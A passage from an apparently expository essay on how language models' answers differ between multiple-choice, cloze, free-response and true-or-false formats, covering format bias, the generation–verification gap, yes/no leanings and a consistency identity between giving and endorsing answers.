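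A model's answer can change even when the plausible options keep their letters and positions. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested questions with 20 options, most of which the model gave almost no probability when it judged them one at a time. Rearranging only these implausible options changed 15.3 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers, and shuffling all the options changed 17.8 percent.

### Synonyms in cloze scoring

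Cloze scoring avoids order effects because the model never sees the options together. But it has a bias of its own, described in *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021). A model divides its probability among all possible strings, including different strings with the same meaning. Only one of these is on the tester's list, so the probability given to the others isn't counted.

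A cloze test might offer "myocardial infarction" and "stroke" as options for completing "A clot that blocks an artery of the heart can cause a ___". In this invented example, a model gives "heart attack" a probability of 0.60, "stroke" 0.06 and "myocardial infarction" 0.04. The two correct phrases have a combined probability of 0.64, but cloze scoring selects "stroke" because it is the more probable of the two options. The model would have been right if the test had offered "heart attack" instead of "myocardial infarction".

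Holtzman and colleagues correct for this with pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer:

PMI = log [ P(answer after the question) / P(answer after a neutral prompt) ]

Suppose the neutral prompt is just "can cause a", and "stroke" has a probability of 0.02 there and the rarer "myocardial infarction" 0.001. The question makes "stroke" 3 times as likely and "myocardial infarction" 40 times as likely. Their PMI scores are then 1.1 and 3.7 (using natural logarithms), so the right answer, "myocardial infarction", ranks higher.

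With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 percent on OpenBookQA, a science test, and from 61.0 to 66.7 percent on CommonsenseQA. It lowered accuracy from 73.5 to 63.3 percent on the easier half of the grade-school science questions. Many correct answers to those questions are stock phrases, so their high baseline probability was useful evidence, which the correction removed.

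The evidence that the correction helps is stronger than the evidence for why it helps. To remove competition entirely, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a set of cause-and-effect questions, so that the model scored one fixed sentence ("the bar closed") after each possible cause. They conclude that competition is the main reason for low cloze scores. But the reversal improved uncorrected accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points across their eight models, compared with 2.9 points for PMI on the original questions. Some of the gain from PMI may therefore come from correcting for answers that are common whatever the question.

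### Errors in marking free answers

A program that matches strings makes similar errors, because it rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. How much this matters depends on the subject. Hua and colleagues ranked models under each of twelve prompts and checked how well the rankings agreed. On questions about stories, the average correlation between rankings was 0.59 when a program counted overlapping words and 0.87 when a language model judged the answers. On mathematics, where software can recognise equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 whether a program or a language model scored the answers.

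Language models tend to be too lenient when they mark answers without a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 80 percent of the errors made by two strong judges, DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini, were wrong answers marked as correct. Given the reference answer, even small models agreed with human markers almost as well as the humans agreed with each other. Humans also disagree, however, and the three people who checked Liu and colleagues' automatic scoring gave the same verdict on only 88 percent of responses.

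Stricter marking therefore widens the gap between multiple choice and free response. Suzgun and colleagues marked leniently in their news test of chatbots, using whichever of three graders gave the highest free-response score. Even so, the gap averaged 21 points across regions for GPT-4o mini and reached 32 points for GPT-5 on Arabic questions, so a gap measured in one language may not hold in another.

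### Bias, noise and differences in demand

Format bias and format noise can hide a model's knowledge without changing what a question requires, but listing the answer options can change the requirement. For example, a model that can eliminate three wrong capitals will pass a four-option question about a country's capital, while an open question requires it to produce the name.

| Effect | Type | Remedy |
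|---|---|---|
| Preference for a letter or position | Bias | Rotate the options, or divide out the preference |
| Competition between synonyms in cloze | Bias | PMI, with mixed results |
| Strict or lenient marking | Bias | A judge with a reference answer |
| Flips between near-tied options | Noise | Combine several orders |
| Lucky guesses | Noise on one question, bias in the average | Chance correction, repetition |
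| Clues in the options | Difference in demand | Rewrite the options |
| Elimination, working backwards, reminders | Difference in demand | None within multiple choice |

A bias towards particular answer letters can account for nearly all of the gap between multiple-choice and free-text scores. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), models judged how urgently patients needed care. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 55.0 percent in multiple choice and 71.7 percent in free text. It got 14 cases right only in free text, and in 13 of those it had chosen B in multiple choice when the answer was C. Randomising which letter stood for which level of urgency raised its multiple-choice score to 69.8 percent, statistically indistinguishable from its free-text score. The same change made little difference to a 12-billion-parameter model.

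Other gaps remain after such corrections. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) gave models the same problems as multiple choice and as calculations to carry out in code. Multiple-choice scores were 12 to 27 points higher, even after correcting for chance and removing questions with faulty answer keys. The stronger models scored within about 3 points of their code results when they answered in prose, so writing code was not the obstacle for them. Models could produce a gap like this by eliminating options or working backwards from them, even if they draw on the same knowledge in both formats.

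## Do models learn to recognise a fact before they can state it?

The graded-access account suggests that models go through a period in training when they can verify a fact but not yet state it. Davidson and colleagues looked for that period by teaching models invented facts, to control exactly what each model had been trained on.

### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

A model has a generation–verification gap when it checks answers better than it produces them. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A factual gap concerns single facts, such as a capital city. Researchers can mark the answers right or wrong and, in a controlled experiment, identify the sentences that taught the fact. A computational gap concerns problems such as Sudoku, where checking a solution takes less work than finding one. These answers are equally easy to mark, but the skill draws on examples scattered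 across the training text. In an aesthetic gap, a model prefers better writing to its own but can't write that well, and nobody can mark the writing objectively.

Models aren't always better at checking answers than producing them, even where checking is easier in theory. In *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), models filtered their own attempts at small Sudoku puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8 percent of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 percentage points, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing. In harder mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they had written correct steps. A model can check a mathematical step by redoing the work, but it can't check that Canberra is a capital this way, so evidence from mathematics doesn't settle whether models recognise facts before they can state them.

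### How to score a verdict

Davidson and colleagues define generation utility as the average probability that the model gives the right answer to an open question. Verification utility combines two abilities:

verification utility = (1 − α) × P(accepts a right answer) + α × P(rejects a wrong answer)

Here α is the share of proposed answers that are wrong, which depends on who is asking. Always replying "true" earns 1 − α and always replying "false" earns α, so the correction for trivial strategies subtracts the better of the two:

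corrected utility = verification utility − max(α, 1 − α)

If half of the proposed answers are wrong, the correction subtracts 0.5, so a perfect verifier scores 0.5. A corrected score is therefore not on the same scale as generation utility, which can reach 1. When a model checks its own answers, α is the model's error rate, and a weak model has to reject most of what it proposes.

### Learning and forgetting invented facts

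Davidson and colleagues used a language model to invent 150 facts, 25 each about politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences, for a total of 1,500. The researchers trained models from four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) at two sizes each, about 3 to 4 billion and 11 to 14 billion parameters.

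The training text contained only statements. After each pass through it, the researchers asked the models to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was right. They phrased each verification question in two ways, "is the answer correct?" and "is the answer incorrect?", so that a model couldn't score well just by tending to agree. They also checked whether the models had started treating Hoibalbali as a cure for real diseases such as malaria. Accuracy on these control questions stayed close to its starting value.

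In every family and at both sizes, verification improved before generation. At some points in training, a model judged facts well above chance but could state almost none of them, which lucky guessing can't explain. The gap mostly closed with further training, and sooner in larger models, although it persisted throughout in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training sentences, fell smoothly while the gap opened and closed, so a developer who watched only the loss would miss the gap.

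The researchers next trained the same models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon lost the ability to state the invented facts. The accuracy of their verdicts fell more slowly and levelled off well above their accuracy in stating the facts, especially in larger models and those that had trained on the invented facts for longer.

*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar pattern after ordinary specialist training. Exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, fell from 65.0 to 44.0 percent, while scores on two multiple-choice exams held steady or rose slightly. The exams use different questions from TriviaQA, so this comparison doesn't track individual facts as the controlled experiment does.

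### Why a verdict can come first

Learning to recognise a fact before being able to state it fits the graded-access account. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, whereas picking one name out of a thousand takes about ten bits.

A made-up example shows how large the gap between recognising a fact and stating it can be. Suppose every candidate cure has a strength in the model's memory. The strengths of wrong candidates vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of right candidates vary around 1.5 with the same spread. A model that accepts any candidate stronger than 0.75 judges candidates correctly 77 percent of the time. The model can name the cure only if the right candidate is stronger than every wrong one, which happens about 5 percent of the time when there are 1,000 wrong candidates. If more training raises the right candidate's average strength to 4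 and the threshold rises to 2, the model judges candidates correctly 98 percent of the time and names the cure 76 percent of the time. A single store of information can therefore produce a gap that opens early and then narrows.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves a related theorem about verifiers that score an answer by how much training raised its probability. Such a verifier can pick out the right answers even if training raised their probability by at most a constant factor. For example, if the right answer starts at one in a million and becomes ten times as likely, the verifier may detect the change, but the model will still write that answer only once in 100,000 attempts. The theorem shows that learning to verify does not require learning to generate, but it doesn't establish that a model asked "true or false?" judges answers this way.

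### The wording of the training text

Another possible reason the models recognised the facts before they could state them is that the open questions were unfamiliar, rather than that the models had learned the facts weakly. The training sentences were statements that named both the drug and the disease. A verification prompt also names both, while the open question used to test generation names only the disease.

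Jang and colleagues show how much the forms used in training can matter. They first trained one small model on practice facts written in five forms: statement, key and value, question and answer, dialogue, and command. A second model, the one that could complete "The capital of X is" but not "- Capital of X:", saw the same practice facts only as statements. Both models then learned the new capitals from identical statements. The first model answered the list prompt correctly 97.7 percent of the time, although it had never seen that form. The second model scored zero, even after four times as much training on the new capitals.

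The practice facts didn't need to be about capitals, or even true. Practice with currencies gave 90 percent accuracy on the list prompt, and practice with countries paired with the wrong capitals gave 64 percent. The first model had therefore learned a way of responding to requests that carried over to new facts. Jang and colleagues traced much of the effect to the model's activations just before the answer. When they copied those activations from a statement prompt into the list prompt that had failed, accuracy rose from 0 to 96 percent, so the second model had already stored the capitals.

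The order in which a model trains on statements and questions also affects how well it answers. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 10,000 people and on questions about half of them, then asked about the other half. A Llama model trained on the biographies first and the questions afterwards answered 35.9 percent correctly, while one trained on a mixture of both answered 74.7 percent. Both could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. The model trained in two stages did worst on details that came late in a biography. It got 79 percent of birth dates, which came first, but 16 percent of employers, which came fifth.

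Verification seems less affected by such mismatches. Models that learn a fact in one direction often fail on the reverse question, such as naming the book a person wrote after reading who wrote it. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), models handle reversed questions well in multiple choice but struggle with them in free response.

An unfamiliar request could therefore explain part of the delay that Davidson and colleagues found. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because their instruction-tuned models had already practised answering questions about many facts and so resemble Jang and colleagues' first model. Asking the models to complete the training sentences as well would show how much of the delay comes from the question form.

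### Accepting the old answer and the new one

In the last training experiment, once the models had learned the original answers, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every sentence and continued training. The models switched to the new answer on open questions and almost stopped giving the old one, but when asked to judge an answer, they accepted both the old and the new. The paper calls this a "multi-verse" state.

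The new sentences contained no statement that the old answer was wrong. For some relations both answers can be correct, since a disease can have two cures. Even when only one can be correct, as with who holds an office now, news reports about a new office-holder seldom add that the previous one no longer holds it.

Graded access explains this result less neatly than it explains the order of learning. If the model kept only one answer per question, new training would overwrite the old answer and the model should then reject it. Graded access can explain the result only if the shared store holds several answers at different strengths. An open question would then produce the strongest answer, while a verification question would test one answer at a time against a fixed threshold, which both the old and new answers could pass.

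Models could also produce this result if they stored the information they use for answering separately from the information they use for judging. Training would then have to change the first store and add the new answer to the second without removing the old one, because the models accepted the new answers as well as the old ones.

A third possible explanation is that the models accepted Hoibalbali because its name had often appeared beside the disease in training, regardless of what the sentences said about the two. The malaria control can't rule this out, since Hoibalbali never appeared beside malaria in training. A better test would be to train the models on sentences saying that another drug does not cure the disease, and see whether they accept that drug too.

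Old answers also survive direct edits to a model's weights. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes edited models that give the new answer to a plain question but return to the old one when the prompt mentions it. In one example, adding the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" was enough to bring back the old answer. A question that asks a model to verify an old answer has to mention that answer, so the question itself may help to bring it back.

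### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Nobody outside the companies knows how often a particular fact appears in a commercial model's training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore compared subjects that get different amounts of coverage, using facts from 2002 to 2024. Closing values of the S&P 500 share index get the most coverage, NBA basketball scores get less, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers get very little. For each fact, they asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models an open question, then asked the models to judge the right answer and an altered one. The altered index values were off by up to 2 percent, the scores by 1 to 10 points, and the lottery draws had two of their five numbers changed.

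The models could neither recognise nor state the oldest and least-covered facts. With more coverage, recognition improved first, and the models could do both well for recent, well-covered facts. They reached that stage earliest for index values and didn't fully reach it for lottery numbers in any year.

The paper gives the example of Alice and Bob, who disagree about the score of a basketball game in 2013. Alice is right. For games of that period, GPT-5.4 gives the right score to an open question 50 percent of the time, accepts a right score 80 percent of the time and rejects a wrong one 88 percent of the time. If Alice and Bob each ask it to check their own version, there are four possible outcomes:

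| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only Alice's score accepted | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Only Bob's score accepted | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Both accepted | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Neither accepted | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

The two verdicts favour the same person in 73 percent of cases, and that person is Alice 97 percent of the time. In the other 27 percent of cases, the verdicts disagree and the dispute continues. These figures assume that the two verdicts are independent.

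Directly comparing 50 percent for generation with 84 percent for verification (the average of 80 and 88) exaggerates the gap. A model that knew half of the scores and tossed a coin for the rest would give correct verdicts 75 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 scored 9 points higher than that. Part of this difference may come from rough memories, since a model that remembers a narrow win can reject a score with a wide margin without knowing the exact result.

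The same calculation changes the overall results. The table gives averages over the index values, basketball scores and lottery numbers, with the models at their low reasoning setting.

| Model | Right in free response | Accepts right answer | Rejects wrong answer | Average verdict | Expected from guessing on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
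| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 68% |

For five of the six models, the average verdict is within two points of what guessing predicts, so the averages for commercial models are weak evidence that they recognise more than they can state. The main evidence for a real gap comes from the invented facts and from subjects with moderate coverage, such as the 2013 games.

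Davidson and colleagues also report that distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, widens the gap between verification and free response. Guessing would widen it too, because a model that knows fewer facts guesses more often, and a guess is right about half the time in verification but almost never in free response. Refusals also add to the gap, since GPT-5.4 nano declined most open questions about the less-covered subjects, while no model declined to give a verdict.

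The researchers used a fourth subject, the weekly Billboard Hot 100 music chart, to test whether models still accept outdated facts. They asked whether a song had held a certain position in a certain week, when it had actually held that position a few weeks earlier or later. The odds that a model correctly rejected these songs were roughly 40 percent lower than for other songs from the top ten. Models were most often confused by songs that were only one week off. This resembles accepting both the old and new versions of an updated fact, but a model that remembered the right position and was vague about the date would make the same mistakes.

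### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

GPT-5.4 accepts right answers 18 points more often than it rejects wrong ones. This bias towards "yes" makes its verdicts less useful than one would expect from their 73 percent average accuracy. If only one proposed answer in ten were wrong, GPT-5.4's verdicts would be right 80 percent of the time, but a program that always replied "true" would be right 90 percent of the time. By the formula for verification utility, GPT-5.4 is more accurate than a program that always gives the same reply only when between about 22 and 69 percent of the proposed answers are wrong.

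More reasoning made OpenAI's models lean further towards "yes". When the researchers raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 91 percent of right answers, up from 71, but rejected only 43 percent of wrong ones, down from 54. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost no lean at either setting. The smaller Gemini models leaned towards "yes" at low effort. At medium effort, the smallest lost its lean but gave slightly fewer correct verdicts overall. Free-response accuracy hardly changed for any model, which suggests that extra reasoning doesn't help models state facts of this kind.

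Some verdicts came from guesses about the prompt rather than from memory. In one answer about a 2002 lottery draw, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that it couldn't look up the numbers and that statements in prompts like this are usually accurate, so it accepted the numbers. In another, it decided that the numbers were probably a test of whether it would make things up, and rejected them.

Earlier studies found the opposite bias, toward negative answers. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) gave four models, including GPT-4o, the same questions in yes-or-no form and as a choice between two statements. All four favoured the negative answer more when they had to say "no" than when they could choose a statement with the same meaning. The bias was strongest on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Offering "I don't know" as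 an answer generally reduced it, and step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it.

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with survey questions. Five models classified passages of legal text, first as a choice between two labels and then as a yes/no question about the first label. In English, the second form raised the number of negative answers by 31 to 203 percent. Most models also said "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then meant agreement. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern. Braun used only one wording for each type of question.

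The direction of the bias therefore varies with the model, task and language. A tester can't assume a bias towards "yes" and subtract it.

### When models judge worse than they produce

Several studies report the opposite of a generation–verification gap. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) gives the example of GPT-4 writing a competent story and then failing a simple question about it, much as ChatGPT rejected the sum 7+8=15 after getting it right. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this more systematically in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*. They had each model write several answers to a question and choose the best, then compared its choice with a random pick from the same set to measure whether the model's judgement added anything.

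In 54 of 56 comparisons, the model's choice was not significantly better than the random pick. On TriviaQA, LLaMA-2 7B's choice was much worse, scoring 20.2 percent against 37.1 for the random pick. The strongest models gained a little, but GPT-4-turbo's score on the same questions rose only from 79.9 to 80.1 percent. Two models trained to fill gaps in text rather than continue it gained 4 to 6 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that learning to continue text may favour producing answers over judging them, though they warn that these models differ in other ways too.

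Much of the result depends on which wrong answers the models are offered. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong answers on TriviaQA with correct answers to other questions, the models were far better at choosing the right answer than at producing it. A model's own mistakes are harder for it to reject because they are answers it is already likely to give.

Such tests also rarely show a model a right answer that it couldn't have written. In *Mind the Gap*, Song and colleagues had Qwen-2 models answer 3,610 factual questions 128 times each, and kept the answers that each model rated most likely to be correct. This changed accuracy by less than one point, even for the largest model, which was right only 41 percent of the time. They conclude that a model either has or hasn't learned a fact, and that having it check its answers adds little. Davidson and colleagues reply that the gap between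 recognising and stating a fact may already have closed for the facts in this test. Filtering also can't help when all 128 answers to a question are wrong, even if the model would have recognised the right one.

Judging answers from other sources gives mixed results. Chandak and colleagues found that verification and generation were about equally hard on MMLU-Pro and competition mathematics, and that smaller models were worse at verification. Both were much harder than picking from a list. In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024), three models answered 905 trivia questions, then marked their own and one another's answers, along with those of a weaker fourth model. GPT-4 answered 88 percent of the questions correctly and marked 80 percent of the answers correctly, while PaLM-2 answered 66 percent and marked 70 percent correctly. GPT-4 failed to mark 7.7 percent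 of its own right answers as correct.

The most direct evidence from that study comes from questions that one model had got wrong and another had got right. GPT-4 accepted the right answer to 35 of the 45 such questions it had got wrong. That looks like recognition without recall, especially as GPT-4 accepted only about 20 percent of wrong answers to questions it could answer itself. PaLM-2 accepted 89 percent of the right answers it had failed to produce, but it also accepted 84 percent of wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly, so its acceptance is weak evidence of recognition.

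## How should the chance of giving an answer relate to the chance of endorsing it?

Someone asked to name a noble gas will probably say "helium" and almost never "krypton", but will readily agree that krypton is a noble gas. People can, without contradicting themselves, accept answers they would rarely give, and so can language models. Measuring a model's inconsistency therefore requires a standard for how often a consistent answerer would give each answer it accepts.

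### Scoring every candidate answer

Li and colleagues' generator–validator test covers only answers that the model has written. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, compare the two roles on a whole range of candidate answers, including some the model would rarely write. After a prompt such as "A poodle is a kind of", they take the probability of the candidate "mammal", or of its first token if it has several. They then ask "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" and take the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Both results become log-odds:

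generator log-odds = ln [ P(answer) / (1 − P(answer)) ]

validator log-odds = ln [ P(Yes) / P(No) ]

The researchers argue that in a consistent model these scores should rise and fall together across all questions and candidates. They measure this with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. The table shows the results for two small open models.

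| Task | Gemma-2-2B, all candidates | Gemma-2-2B, right answers only | Llama-3.2-3B, all candidates | Llama-3.2-3B, right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a category (a bee is an insect) | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Finding a synonym in context | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Trivia questions | – | 0.19 | – | 0.13 |
| Last word of a passage | – | 0.06 | – | 0.09 |

The trivia and passage tests contained only right answers, so their correlations should be compared with 0.55 rather than 0.76. Including wrong answers raises the correlation, because right answers tend to get higher scores on both measures. Even by that comparison, the two scores are only weakly related for trivia.

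A constant leaning towards "yes" adds the same amount to every validator score, so it doesn't change the correlation between generator and validator scores. It does raise the rate at which a model endorses its own answers, which makes that rate a less reliable measure. Training Gemma-2-2B on trivia examples where its two roles agreed raised this rate from 81 to 99.9 percent, which a model could achieve by always replying "yes", but barely changed the correlation.

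But the correlation also misses errors that matter to a user. *RankAlign* describes a method that trains a model to rank answers in the same order whether it is giving or judging them. On trivia, the method raised the correlation for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 0.19 to 0.65, but the share of right answers that the model accepted fell from 64 percent to zero.

### Questions with several right answers

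When a model is asked to name a noble gas, there are seven right answers, and its probabilities for all possible answers must add up to 1. If it divided its answers equally among the gases, it would name each one about 14 percent of the time. Its probabilities of accepting each answer don't have to add up to 1, and a well-informed model should accept each of the seven with a probability close to 1. The right answers would then have nearly equal validator scores even if their generator scores varied widely, so the correlation between the two scores among right answers could be close to zero without any inconsistency.

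On the noble-gas question, a consistent validator has to be more confident than the generator, although Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues argued that it should not be. Synonyms and long answers cause the same problem here as in cloze scoring.

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers. The questions came from the same templates ("Name one person who received this award between these years"), so they differed mainly in how many answers were right. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

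| | One right answer | Six right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| P(True) for the model's answer | 79.2% | 75.4% |

When a question had more right answers, the model was right more often but its answers agreed with each other less. A tester who treats agreement as a sign of knowledge would conclude that the model knew less. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, agreement fell by only about 6 points, probably because it has learned fewer of the right answers and so has fewer to alternate between.

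P(True) was much more stable, as one would expect of a verdict on a single answer, but that did not make it a better guide to accuracy. It was far too high on the questions with one right answer, and it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than agreement did, even when the researchers mixed all four kinds of question.

### What a consistent answerer would do

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised answerer with a single set of beliefs and derives how its chance of giving an answer must relate to its chance of endorsing that answer. Three of the researchers also worked on *RankAlign*.

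Every possible answer to a question is either valid or invalid, but the answerer isn't certain which, so its beliefs are a probability for each possible set of valid answers. On the noble-gas question, it might give 90 percent to the set of all seven gases, 5 percent to the set missing only krypton and 5 percent to the set missing only helium.

The chance of endorsing an answer is the total probability of the sets that contain it. In this example, that is 95 percent each for krypton and helium.

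To give an answer, the answerer picks a set at random according to these probabilities, then chooses one member of the set. It never chooses an answer from outside the set. Rodriguez and colleagues base this rule on a maxim of the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers should not say what they believe to be false. How it chooses within the set is a matter of habit, and it may strongly favour helium. If *a* is the average rate at which it chooses an answer when that answer is in the set, then

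P(give) = P(endorse) × a

Now suppose that someone asks for a wrong answer. The answerer picks a set in the same way but chooses something outside it, by a separate habit. If *b* is the average rate at which it chooses an answer when that answer is outside the set, then

P(give as wrong) = (1 − P(endorse)) × b

Solving the two equations for P(endorse) and 1 − P(endorse), and dividing one by the other, gives the main result:

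P(endorse) / (1 − P(endorse)) = [ P(give) / P(give as wrong) ] × r, where r = b / a

The left side is the validator's odds. The identity is exact unless the answerer is completely certain about the answer. If r is 1, these odds equal the ratio of two generator probabilities. Dividing by the probability of giving an answer as a wrong answer removes the effect of how common that answer is, so Rodriguez and colleagues call the logarithm of the ratio a frequency-corrected score.

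Because *a* in the first equation is at most 1, a consistent answerer never gives an answer more often than it endorses it. A model that nearly always completes a sum correctly but rejects the result when asked to check it is inconsistent, no matter how many right answers there are. If the answerer is sure that a question has exactly one right answer, with one way of writing it, then *a* is 1 and the probabilities of giving and endorsing an answer are equal. For example, an answerer that gives Canberra as Australia's capital 73 percent of the time should accept Canberra 73 percent of the time.

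*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a related limit on average error rates. It counts a model as judging a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and tests these judgments on an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors. The model's error rate when generating is then at least twice its error rate when judging, minus two terms that are usually small. For example, a model that has never seen certain people's birthdays may misjudge half of the test statements about them but will get nearly every birthday wrong when asked to generate it. The model therefore makes fewer errors when judging than when generating, even though both use the same probabilities.

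### The noble gases in numbers

The table applies the identity to helium and krypton. In the first two rows, the answerer chooses each gas at the same rate whether it is trying to answer correctly or incorrectly. In the third row, it tends to choose krypton when trying to answer incorrectly.

| Answer | P(endorse) | a | b | P(give) | P(give as wrong) | Ratio | r | Ratio × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
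| Helium | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 19 | 1 | 19 |
| Krypton | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 19 | 1 | 19 |
| Krypton, favoured as a wrong answer | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.0025 | 7.6 | 2.5 | 19 |

The ratio is 19 for both helium and krypton, which matches the validator's odds of 0.95 to 0.05. But the answerer gives helium 25 times as often as krypton, so a tester who looked only at its answers might wrongly think it doubted that krypton was a noble gas.

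In the third row, the answerer's beliefs are the same, but the ratio falls to 7.6. A tester who assumed that r was 1 would infer that the answerer endorses krypton 88 percent of the time instead of the actual 95 percent. The tester couldn't detect this mistake from the answers alone, because r depends on habits that the tester can't observe separately.

### Do language models meet the assumptions?

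Rodriguez and colleagues say that language models are not rational agents of this kind. The identity is useful for measuring them only to the extent that three assumptions roughly hold.

The identity requires a model's probabilities to be consistent with a single set of beliefs. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested this by asking seven models for the probability of a claim and, separately, for the probabilities from which it can be calculated. For example, the probability that a report is true can be calculated from the probability that its source is careful and the probabilities that the report is true if the source is careful and if it isn't. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and calculated answers differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Four of the seven models had inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, although GPT-6.1 Sol's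 were small. The models could reason before answering, and all the evidence was in the prompt, so the study shows little about whether models' probabilities are consistent for facts recalled from memory.

Testers usually read a model's verdict from the probability of "yes" as the next token, but this method can give inconsistent verdicts. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not apply. The two "yes" probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.29 on average. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model rejected both the statement and its negation. The word "not" was not the only cause, because the model also gave too little probability to the equivalent claim that one of the other two labels applied. When the model wrote its probabilities as numbers, the average error fell to 0.12. Some of the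 mismatch between the chance of giving an answer and the chance of endorsing it must therefore come from how testers read the verdict.

The identity requires the probability that a model gives an answer when trying to answer incorrectly. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate this by asking the model for an incorrect answer, and they acknowledge that developers do not train models for such requests. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) asked for wrong answers, had the model rewrite them three times to be more wrong, and rated the results. On mathematics problems, the answers ranged from almost correct to nonsensical. Asking for an incorrect answer may therefore be an imperfect way to sample the answers a model believes are false.

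A stand-in that takes less compute is the probability of the answer without the question, which is close to the PMI correction that Holtzman and colleagues use for cloze. It fits the identity less well, because if the answerer chooses valid answers in proportion to how common they are, dividing the chance of giving an answer by its frequency yields a score proportional to P(endorse), not to the odds. The answers keep the same order, but an endorsement probability of 0.99 scores only slightly higher than one of 0.95, while the odds differ by a factor of about five.

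Nobody can measure the factor r directly, even for simple questions. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that it should be near 1 if both habits reflect only how common an answer is. That condition is not quite enough, because an answer usually has more competitors among the wrong answers than among the right ones, which makes *b* smaller than *a*. This is mostly harmless within a single question, because r would be about the same for every candidate, and a constant factor shifts all the corrected scores equally without changing their correlation with the verdicts. Comparisons across questions are less reliable, and no comparison is reliable if r varies between candidates, as it does for krypton in the third row of the table.

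The identity also assumes that seeing a proposed answer does not change the answerer's beliefs, but a proposal can be evidence. Suppose a model considers 20 basketball scores equally likely. Asked for the score, it will give the right one 5 percent of the time. If it knows that testers propose the right score half of the time, and otherwise one of the other 19 at random, it should give any proposed score a 50 percent chance of being right. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned roughly this way when it accepted the lottery numbers in Davidson and colleagues' test. A gap between recognising and stating a single fact can therefore arise without inconsistency.

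### How much of the gap disappears

Rodriguez and colleagues applied both corrections to models without training them further. They collected right and wrong responses to each prompt, computed the correlation between the generator and validator scores for that prompt, and averaged the correlations over prompts. For one prompt, the model had to rewrite a sentence as an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. A short email with too few placeholders had a higher generator score than a correct one, and the correlation across the candidate emails was −0.24. Dividing by each email's probability without the prompt raised the correlation to 0.64.

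The averages improved less. The first column of results below shows the raw correlation. The second shows the correlation after dividing by the probability of the answer when the model is asked for a wrong answer, and the last shows it after dividing by the probability of the answer with no question.

| Task | Model | Raw | Asked for a wrong answer | No question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | Gemma-2-9b | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
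| Writing Python functions | Gemma-4-31b | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Naming an example of a category | Gemma-2-9b | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

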